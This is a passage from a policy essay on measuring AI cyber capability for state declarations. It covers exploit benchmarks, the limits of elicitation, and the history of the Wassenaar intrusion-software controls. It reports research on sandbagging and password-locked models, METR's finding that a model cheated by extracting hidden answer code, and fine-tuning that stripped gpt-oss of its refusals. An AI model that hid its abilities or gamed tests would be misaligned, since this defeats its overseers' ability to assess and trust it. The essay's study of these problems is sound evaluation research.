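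The false alarms remained, so clearbluejar added a stage that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach the flagged code. This cut the 30 findings to 5. The known flaw had not been among the 30, but when clearbluejar fed it in separately, the new stage kept it all five times. The change made the output far easier to use but didn't show that the model could find more flaws.

Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, published the most ambitious replication on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, in August 2026. In his system, a coordinating agent keeps a journal of the investigation and decides which specialised agent to use next. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system identified the flaw but did not prove it by running anything. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it produced a working crash. The test was not blind, because he already knew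 what the flaw was.

His later runs are better evidence. Provos reports previously unknown flaws in four widely used open-source projects. For one of the projects, he redirected the system's requests to GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and changed nothing else. Using GLM, the system found an 18-year-old flaw without his help, although he used a stronger model to judge its severity. Five GLM runs averaged 27 million tokens, compared with roughly 10 million for a run with a Claude model, and a smaller model could not operate the system at all. Provos concludes that the model must meet a minimum level of quality, and that open-weight models now do. He has withheld the details until the maintainers publish fixes, so outsiders can't yet check the new finds.

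Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell or promote. AISLE has advertised its own product as "Mythos" at home. Semgrep, which makes conventional scanning software, found that models did better when such software first chose the code for them to examine. clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building these systems, and Provos promotes his own framework, though it is free. Anthropic sells access to its models, and a reputation for dangerous skill also brings publicity. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* adds, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. These interests may explain why AISLE tested recognition, where cheap models do well, while Anthropic emphasised exploits.

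### Same system, different models

Another company, Vidoc Security, ran two models in the same open-source coding agent and tested them on the OpenBSD flaw. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 reproduced it in three runs out of three and GPT-5.4 in none. Three runs is a tiny sample, but the difference is hard to explain if the capability comes almost entirely from the system around the model.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports results on its 32-step simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Both models had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

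It is less certain that the models also had the same scaffold, because AISI does not describe the one it used. McFadyen and colleagues note that the original evaluation of this range used a standard agent with a common set of security tools, and AISI probably kept that arrangement for Mythos Preview. If so, the six-step gap comes from the model, but if AISI gave the newer model a better scaffold, the scaffold explains some of the gap. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alerts.

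*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain the increase from three to six, but the newer version also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A declaration that listed only "Mythos Preview" would not specify which version it covered.

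Exploit-building tests have better-documented conditions. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models two hours to exploit each of 898 known vulnerabilities, with common defences switched off on the targets. Four of the models ran in the same coding agent, Claude Code. Of these, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 for 15, Opus 4.7 for 7 and GLM-5.1 for 4.

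Even here, the set-ups did not match completely. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions and that Anthropic ran its own models. The file could matter, since one extra sentence nearly tripled a small model's score in the Naptime tests, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The time limit doesn't explain the gap either. When Wang and colleagues extended it to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding at new tasks well after two hours.

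*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) matched conditions more closely by running nine models in the same simple program, with the same prompt, tools and limit of 300 turns. The models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with its normal defences on. Mythos Preview gained full control, meaning that it could run code of its choosing, on 18 of the flaws, while none of the other eight models did so on any.

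Lee and Brumley then changed the system slightly by having their program coach the models during a run, for example by telling a model that had stopped early to continue. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws gave a model at least partial control inside V8's protected area, and how many gave it full control, in the best of three runs.

| Model | Partial control, no coaching | Partial control, coaching | Full control, no coaching | Full control, coaching |
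|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The same coaching greatly helped GPT-5.5, made no difference to Opus 4.7 and coincided with a sharp drop in Gemini's score, partly because more of Gemini's runs broke off with technical errors. GPT-5.5 gained full control on one flaw when OpenAI's own coding tool replaced the standard program. This effect of the system is real but small compared with the gap between zero and 18.

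Although the turns were equal, an average run cost about $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5. More importantly, all these systems were simple or off the shelf. Nobody in the study spent months building a specialised exploit-writing system around GPT-5.5, so the results show only that the model mattered more than the particular systems Lee and Brumley tried.

Testing models with the same harness is a fair way to compare them, but it may not show the most that each can do. Suppose a model scored 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one designed around its own features. The 60% would be the right figure for ranking it against other models, but a government that wanted to know what people could get the model to do would need the 95%.

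*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, comes closest to settling the original dispute. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits.

Epoch AI could not tell how much of a recent rise in reported software flaws came from Mythos Preview's capability and how much from the money spent on using it. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the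 model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it usually raises fewer false alarms.

### A system that anyone can install

RAND, an American research organisation, has evidence against relying on the assumption that capability depends on elaborate systems only experts can build. If it did, a state might at least watch those experts. In an earlier study, RAND gave people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve capture-the-flag tasks. Even those with some security background almost never solved the harder tasks, and the benefit from AI was not statistically significant.

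RAND then repeated the tasks with Claude Code, an ordinary commercial coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person running the agent did little beyond dealing with hung processes.

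The researchers ran this second test themselves, so the claim about novices is an inference, though a reasonable one given how little the operator contributed. In one case, a model also benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the target. Because both the model and the system had changed since 2025, the study can't show how much each contributed to the result. The more useful finding for a declaration is that building the system didn't require a specialist. If a state left such a tool out of its tests because it assumed only experts would have one, it would badly understate what ordinary users could do.

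### What a state would list

Model and system do not contribute fixed shares. In the notation introduced earlier, C(m, e) is the share of tasks that model m solves under elicitation e. If the two simply added up, it would be possible to write

C(m, e) = a(m) + b(e)

and a better system would be worth the same number of points to every model. The coaching in *ExploitBench* was worth nine more flaws to GPT-5.5, none to Opus 4.7 and minus eight to Gemini. A state therefore can't measure the benefit of a new scaffold on one model and add it to the declared levels of all the others.

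In spring 2026, a list of capable models would have worked fairly well for exploit-building against well-defended software, because very few models could do it and changing the harness did not enable many others. The list would have to identify exact versions, and it would soon grow. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

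The same list would be nearly useless for declaring the ability to find flaws. Free models can do some of this work inside a scanner that costs almost nothing, so a state would have to list most of the competent models in the world, including ones it does not control. It could declare its systems instead, but they are hard to count. It isn't obvious whether a state would have to declare a new system after swapping only the model, as Provos did, or after keeping the model and adding one stage, as clearbluejar did. Ten models, twenty scaffolds and five budgets make 1,000 combinations, not counting systems that use several models together. In *ExploitGym*, the best single model built 157 exploits, while all the models' runs combined, including some with the six-hour limit, produced 239.

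Models are still more practical to list than systems, because they are scarce, expensive to make and easy to identify. But a capability level belongs to a combination of model and system. An entry for a model would therefore need to include its version, each system the state has tried it in, including any where it worked alongside other models, and the result for each.

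## Can a test show what a model cannot do?

A state would not have to list every combination of model and system if a test could show that none of them exceeds some level. But a tester who has tried the set-ups e₁ to eₖ knows only that, apart from measurement error,

C\* ≥ the highest of C(m, e₁), …, C(m, eₖ)

where C\* is again the best result within a given user's reach. A further experiment can raise this lower limit but can never turn it into an upper one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but, with current methods, no upper bounds.

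An upper limit also needs a rule about what help counts. If an expert may type in the solution, every model's limit is 100%. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, exclude prompts that themselves supply the capability. A prompt may ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. They write that even with this restriction, it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a good prompt may exist that nobody has found. Their definition also leaves out capabilities that further training could add, an omission that matters a great deal once other people have the weights.

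### How much a failure counts

A failure is still evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the test was to produce a success if the model had the capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that look for harmful answers, and the same arithmetic applies to cyber tasks. Let q₁ be the chance that one run succeeds if the model has the capability, and q₀ the chance of an apparent success if it does not. Then n independent failures multiply the odds that the model has the capability by

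Λ = [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]ⁿ

In one of Kaur's illustrations, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so a single failure cuts the odds to a ninth. In another, q₁ is 0.001 and q₀ is 0.0005, and even 520 failures cut the odds only to 0.77 times their starting value. Kaur therefore recommends tests that separate the two cases sharply over tests that are just larger.

If the question is how often a model succeeds, finding no successes in a set of runs can be stronger evidence than finding one. Suppose the success rate is either 1% or 0.5%. In 520 runs, the higher rate would produce about five successes on average and the lower rate between two and three. No successes would favour the lower rate by almost 14 to 1, while exactly one would favour it by about 7 to 1. But if the question is whether the model can do the task at all, one success shows that it can, provided the scoring is sound.

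For a fixed set-up, ordinary statistics give an upper limit on a model's success rate. A model that fails twelve runs out of twelve could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence, and more runs would narrow that range. But q₁ depends on the set-up as much as on the model. If the set-up lacks something essential, q₁ is close to zero, Λ is close to 1, and the number of failures makes no difference. In the Naptime tests, GPT-4 Turbo never fully solved a buffer overflow task with the original prompt, and another thousand such failures would have given no evidence of how it would score with a debugger.

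### An argument for an upper limit

The best case for an upper limit starts from the people who would use the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety research organisation, describes "human-bounding elicitation", in which a team of testers stands in for the users whom the developer worries about. If the team is at least as dangerous as those users, its best result should limit theirs. The argument needs four premises:

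1. The testers are at least as able as the users they stand in for.
2. They have the same access to the model and at least as large a budget.
3. Their results have stopped rising.
4. Conditions stay fixed afterwards.

If all four hold, we can reasonably conclude that no such user will do much better than the testers did. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is likely more skilled. They can't match the whole open-source community, but that community publishes its methods, so the contractors can read about a better scaffold as soon as the terrorists can.

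A state intelligence service is a much harder case. To check the first premise, testers have to compare labour and skills, but they can't count a secret service's staff or inspect its methods. Publication no longer gives both sides the same methods, because the service can read what the testers publish and keep its own work secret. Private methods can also achieve much more than public results show. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, a co-founder of the security company Armadin says that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. He was describing his own product and the article includes no scores, but an agency with more money could attempt the same thing in secret.

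Under an agreement, the state adversary may also be the state making the declaration. It knows its own secret methods, so it could run the right test, but foreign inspectors would then have to trust the party they were checking.

A developer can give testers access to a model more easily than it can match an attacker's budget. It can provide the weights, or at least a version that doesn't refuse requests, along with permission to fine-tune it. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one developer promises to scale the resources for elicitation to those of the relevant attackers. The reviewers asked what resources the developer assumed the attackers had, and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. If the attacker is an intelligence service, nobody outside that service can say what resources it has.

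A plateau in test results shows that the testers have run out of ideas or that the test has no harder tasks, not that the model has reached its limit. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a popular set of capture-the-flag tasks on which an early study reported success rates of up to 40%. A later team reached 92% after five weeks of work. The paper attributes both figures to GPT-4o, but the early study dates from 2023, before OpenAI released that model, so a newer model probably accounts for part of the gain.

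Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose training methods and scaffolds keep improving. It suggests testing under current conditions and repeating the tests as methods improve. This works as long as the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result.

### Opening the work to outsiders

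Letting more people try can strengthen the first premise. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research did this in March 2025 by adding AI tracks to two hacking competitions run with the training company Hack The Box.

The first had 20 challenges, 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. All the challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), and an agent could solve them without connecting to another machine. Petrov and Volkov aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half, based on how their own agent had done on older tasks of the same style. Four of the seven competing agents solved 19 of the 20, and Petrov and Volkov's own agent solved 14.

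Of the agents that reached 19, one had taken its team about 500 hours to develop, another had taken 17, and a third was Claude Code with a prompt for such competitions. The test could not distinguish between them because it had almost no harder tasks left. The teams also chose their own set-ups, so the results don't isolate the effect of elicitation on any one model.

The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. Only two AI teams entered, with four agents in total. The best agent solved 20 challenges. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had done well a week earlier, solved 5, because about two thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines and its software could not do that. If Palisade had been the only tester, the recorded score would have been 8% instead of 32%.

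Competitions like these can raise a lower limit quickly and cheaply. They are a less convincing way to find the upper limit, because the people with the best methods may not enter. Petrov and Volkov invited nine companies that build offensive AI systems, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most didn't reply. (The 500-hour system came from a company that volunteered.) Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies already have customers or prove themselves in other ways. A secret service would have even less reason to enter.

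### A developer's worst case

In August 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI took the other approach and put far more resources behind a single team. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who could collect relevant data but could not train such a model from scratch.

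Wallace and colleagues first trained the model not to refuse unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it on cyber tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The practice set held 264 capture-the-flag challenges, some at high school or university level and others with no fixed level. The model had a terminal with security tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

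The extra training made little difference. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than OpenAI's o3, and no model completed any of the ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on successful runs by a stronger model, and had it choose the best of several next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

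They explain that the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and that browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, problems OpenAI had already worked on in its general training. Further training improves a model less when the developer has already done a lot of it, which fits with the much larger relative gain that Wei and colleagues got from $36 of computing on an older model.

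The study is good evidence that the third premise can hold for a particular set of methods. The failures on the easy ranges are also informative in Kaur's sense, because a model capable of serious attacks would very probably complete an easy range in any reasonable set-up. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that, even after this training, the model did not reach the "High" cyber level in the company's safety policy.

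OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below the High level, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. But that judgement also rested on tests, which give only a lower limit on what a model can do. If the testers had missed part of what o3 could do, a model that scored below o3 might be closer to the High threshold than it appeared.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, that their scaffold was simple, and that they did not combine gpt-oss with other models. They also fitted a curve to success rates over repeated attempts and estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take about 367 attempts at each. They note that this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching copied source code, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

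METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, a deadline that wouldn't bind a foreign intelligence service. Later work covered areas the study hadn't measured. For example, Fort's scanner found the known FreeBSD flaw using the smaller gpt-oss model. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion about its own threshold, but it shows that a capability limit estimated from competition puzzles and small cyber ranges can miss a useful skill.

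### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Neither Palisade nor OpenAI could tell how close it had come to C\*, because nobody knows what C\* is. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability they know a model has, then trying to recover it themselves or asking others to try.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked models in 2024. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the original performance without the password. On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions was often enough, and sometimes a single solution recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples.

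The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from a weaker model, performance usually stopped short of the locked model's true level, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the model on its own attempts, without examples, by signaling only whether each attempt was right or wrong. This recovered most of the programming ability, but it worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model at first almost never produced a right answer for the training to reinforce.

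In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five versions of a larger model, two with hidden abilities and three without, and another team tried to identify which were which. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When it was allowed to train the models, a single correct worked answer to a test question was enough to restore full performance in the two models with hidden abilities. But similar training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a jump in score did not prove that an ability had been deliberately hidden, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

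The result is encouraging for anyone seeking an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because recovering hidden performance matters more for that purpose than detecting that it was hidden. But the method needed a correct answer to the same kind of question, and training on other tasks did not work. The second team took its examples from a stronger model, but nobody can supply a worked example of an attack beyond the ability of every available expert and model. In cyber, automatic checking can partly make up for the lack of examples, but only if the model sometimes succeeds without them.

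Using few examples can also make results vary widely between trials. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on four examples recovered an average score of 58.6 on a test of hazardous knowledge, with a spread of 7.5 points either way across five trials. With sixteen examples, the average was 64.1 and the spread was 0.9. A tester who had only four examples and ran one trial might record a score well below what the same method usually achieves.

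Researchers have since made hidden abilities harder to recover. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes test models whose known skill at finding flaws in code stayed hidden under much of the elicitation the researchers tried. A model may also underperform of its own accord when tested.

All these experiments measure whether testers can recover a level of performance that the model had already shown. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their method doesn't cover what new tools or further training could add. A technique could recover 100% of a hidden ability and still fall far short of C\*.

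### Three scores from one set of runs

Testers who agree on the model, the system and the tasks may still disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% reliability. It used general software tasks, so the results do not measure cyber capability.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such runs:

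| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the test's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer to begin with.

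METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense for estimating how well a model does software work without cheating. The rule is less clearly right for estimating an upper limit, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. In a cyber test, breaking the intended rules may even demonstrate the skill being tested. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the scoring problem is partly an elicitation problem.

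METR instead based its conclusion on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged from these that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research work.

### Margins, forecasts and repeated tests

METR's judgement suggests a reasonable reply to the arguments so far. Engineers estimate the load on a bridge, add a margin and inspect the bridge regularly, but they don't prove that it can never fail. Nuclear inspectors also settle for credible assurance, so it would be odd to demand proof only from AI testers.

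The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, shows what such an argument could look like for cyber. The developer identifies ways a model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to represent them, and explains why the results support the claim that the risk is acceptable. A reader can then dispute one step, such as the assumed budget, without having to accept or reject the whole conclusion.

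The size of the margin is hard to set, though, because the known gaps between first and later results vary widely. The additional methods in the gpt-oss study gained at most four points. In Palisade's second competition, the best agent scored 24 points higher than Palisade's own. The capture-the-flag score that rose from 40% to 92% would have needed a margin of 52 points, though part of that rise probably reflects a newer model. If a government used the largest figure for every model, it would have to treat a score of 48% as a possible 100%, and the limit would rule out nothing. To justify a smaller margin, it would need evidence about the particular model and the users in question. Testers can gather that evidence for criminals and hobbyists from published tools and prices, but they would mostly be guessing about a state with secret methods.

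Forecasts have a mixed record. In its report on GPT-5, METR predicted that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain serious risks. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in METR's account, found a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A forecast that is later checked, with an honest range, is about as good as this kind of evidence gets. Palisade's forecast of 50% for its first competition, made by people who build such agents, proved far too low within days.

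Trends are also least reliable where secret work matters most, because they are based on what public testers have achieved with the models and methods available to them. A breakthrough inside an intelligence service would not appear in the data until somebody else repeated it or the service used it.

Repeated tests can correct both margins and forecasts if some tasks are hard enough to show an improvement. The same Armadin co-founder told Axios that his company considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. American agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Secret tasks are less likely to end up in a model's training data, but another government can't easily judge whether they are hard enough or whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to solve them.

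A retest's value depends on what people can do with the result. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict access when a new scaffold raises the score above the old margin. If the weights are public, or another state has stolen them, the retest comes too late to limit who has the capability, but defenders may still use the warning to repair their systems sooner.

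## How does this differ from the dual-use ambiguity of cyber tools?

Governments had trouble writing rules for cyber tools long before AI models could use them. Most programs that help an intruder also help a defender, so owning one is weak evidence of hostile plans. Latent AI capability adds uncertainty about how powerful a tool might turn out to be. States can't rely only on what has worked for ordinary hacking tools, because nearly all of that experience concerns what a tool is for.

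### Tools that both sides use

Metasploit is a framework with a large library of ready-made exploits. Security teams use it for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, imitates an intruder who already has a foothold in a network, so that defenders can practise detecting one. Criminals and state hackers use both tools, often with pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. The commands can be identical in a test and in a crime. The difference is whether the system's owner agreed, which nobody can tell by examining the software.

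Defenders can't avoid the problem by giving up exploits. In Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, compares a working exploit to a physicist's experiment because a researcher can't claim that a flaw exists without one. False alarms like those in Fort's test give maintainers good reason to ask for that proof.

### Trying to define a hacking tool

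The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 of them in 2013, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export should require a government licence. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that spied on dissidents. Britain and France negotiated the addition, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018).

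The drafters tried to define the software by what it does, so that officials would not have to judge anyone's intentions. Under their definition, intrusion software evades monitoring or defeats protective measures, and then extracts data, alters data, or changes a program's standard execution path so that it follows outside instructions. The controls covered systems for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

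Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that the drafters had confused a technique with one of its uses. Detours, a Microsoft software library, intercepts running programs and changes what they do, so it fits the definition of intrusion software. Companies use it to monitor software and apply security patches. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in much the same way. The controls would also have covered research tools that generate exploits automatically, which can help defenders decide which flaws to fix first.

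Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, added the more basic objection that the drafters' definition still depended on intent. A program has a "standard" course only in the sense that its programmers intended one, and there is no general technical way to determine that intention from the code. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for limits on surveillance exports, called overreach one of the major dangers of such controls.

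The United States proposed its own version in 2015. The Commerce Department said that commercial penetration-testing products would need licences, and that any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national might need one too. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) names Metasploit as one of the tools that such a reading would have covered. Security companies, independent researchers and civil liberties groups protested, and the department withdrew the proposal. American negotiators then tried to narrow the Wassenaar text itself, failing in 2016 but succeeding in December 2017.

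According to Hinck, the control on software now applies to programs designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than anything designed to operate or communicate with it. The changes also exempt updates authorised by a system's owner and technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, although national authorities may still check that it is being shared for those purposes. The White House cybersecurity coordinator told CyberScoop that he applauded the work, but the broad definition of intrusion software stayed in place.

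The American rule came in October 2021. It included a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports that the start date was delayed to 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

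The exemptions depend on the exporter's purpose. As Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains, technology for developing intrusion software is exempt from the control when the exporter sends it for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The same technology could need a licence if the exporter sent it for another purpose. Exporters may lie about their purpose, but they know what it is, and their contracts and emails may reveal it.

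### Why some technologies escape arms control

Export controls don't require states to inspect one another. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, set out to explain why states have managed to agree on arms limits for some dual-use technologies and not for others. They start with distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It has four attributes, and cyber weapons do badly on all of them:

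| Attribute | A case that is easy to tell apart | Cyber weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Warships have heavy guns and armour | Attackers and defenders run the same network scanner |
| Development pathway | Shipyards build warships to special designs and mass-produce merchant ships | Spyware firms develop for military and commercial customers alike |
| Deployment | Armies put missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets stand on open launch pads | A penetration-testing firm may look like a state's reserve force |
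| Speed of conversion | Turning civilian radar into air defence is slow | Switching a tool to military use can be quick |

Their other dimension is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheap each further use is. Inspecting a highly integrated technology risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear plants are hard to tell from weapons facilities but have few other uses, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much about the rest of their armed forces. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, states need intrusive inspections, but accepting them would expose too many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

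Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and split some into periods, for a total of 29 cases. Five of the cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they count the convention's serious verification problems as support for their theory.

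Rockets provide some of their best evidence, because the technology changed while the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals. In 1964 the two countries failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

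### How far to trust the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe grade each case as either high or low on each dimension, after judging which attributes matter most. They study only five cases, and politics could explain some of the failures. In their account of cyber weapons, Russia repeatedly proposed disarmament treaties and the United States consistently opposed the idea. A state that expects to gain from a weapon may refuse to limit it, even if the limit would be easy to verify. Vaynman and Volpe accept that other factors matter and claim only that technology has a separate effect.

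They treat export controls unevenly. They count the limits on drone exports that the Wassenaar members adopted in 1996 as an agreement, but their cyber entry omits the same group's 2013 controls on intrusion software and records no agreement. Including those controls would add an exception to the dead zone, but a mild one, because the members never agreed to inspect each other. The theory would still fit the evidence if it predicted no verified agreements rather than no agreements at all.

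There appears to be no published challenge to the grading of cyber weapons. Burgers and Robinson (2018) had already reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Keep Dreaming*, arguing that states could neither trace cyber weapons to their makers nor restrict them without harming their own security industries. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, builds on Vaynman and Volpe but argues that distinguishability in AI varies a good deal between a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems built on it and its deployment, so one grade for the whole technology would hide those differences.

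Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too. They accept that uncertainty about what AI can do may be an obstacle in the short term, but they expect the trouble with inspections to outlast it. The uncertainty may not fade, though, because every new model, scaffold or training method can renew it.

### Uncertain purpose and uncertain magnitude

Suppose a state runs a model at a marked military base and openly says it is for attacking enemy networks. Distinguishability is perfect because everyone knows the model's purpose, but nobody knows how much it could do with a better scaffold. Now suppose inspectors find a documented exploit that works against one old version of one program. They know almost exactly what it can do, but not whether its owner means to test a network or break into one. Uncertainty about capability and uncertainty about purpose can each exist without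 the other, so an agreement could remove one and leave the other in place.

| | Dual-use tool | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Purpose: what the holder will use it for | Magnitude: how much anyone could get it to do |
| Who knows the answer | Usually the holder | Possibly nobody, or an outsider with better methods |
| What inspection reveals | Functions, and perhaps records of the holder's plans | Results under the conditions that someone has tried |
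| How fast it changes | As fast as the holder can change its mind | Within hours of fine-tuning, or when anyone publishes a better scaffold |
| How a declaration goes wrong | Mostly through lying | Through lying or honest ignorance |

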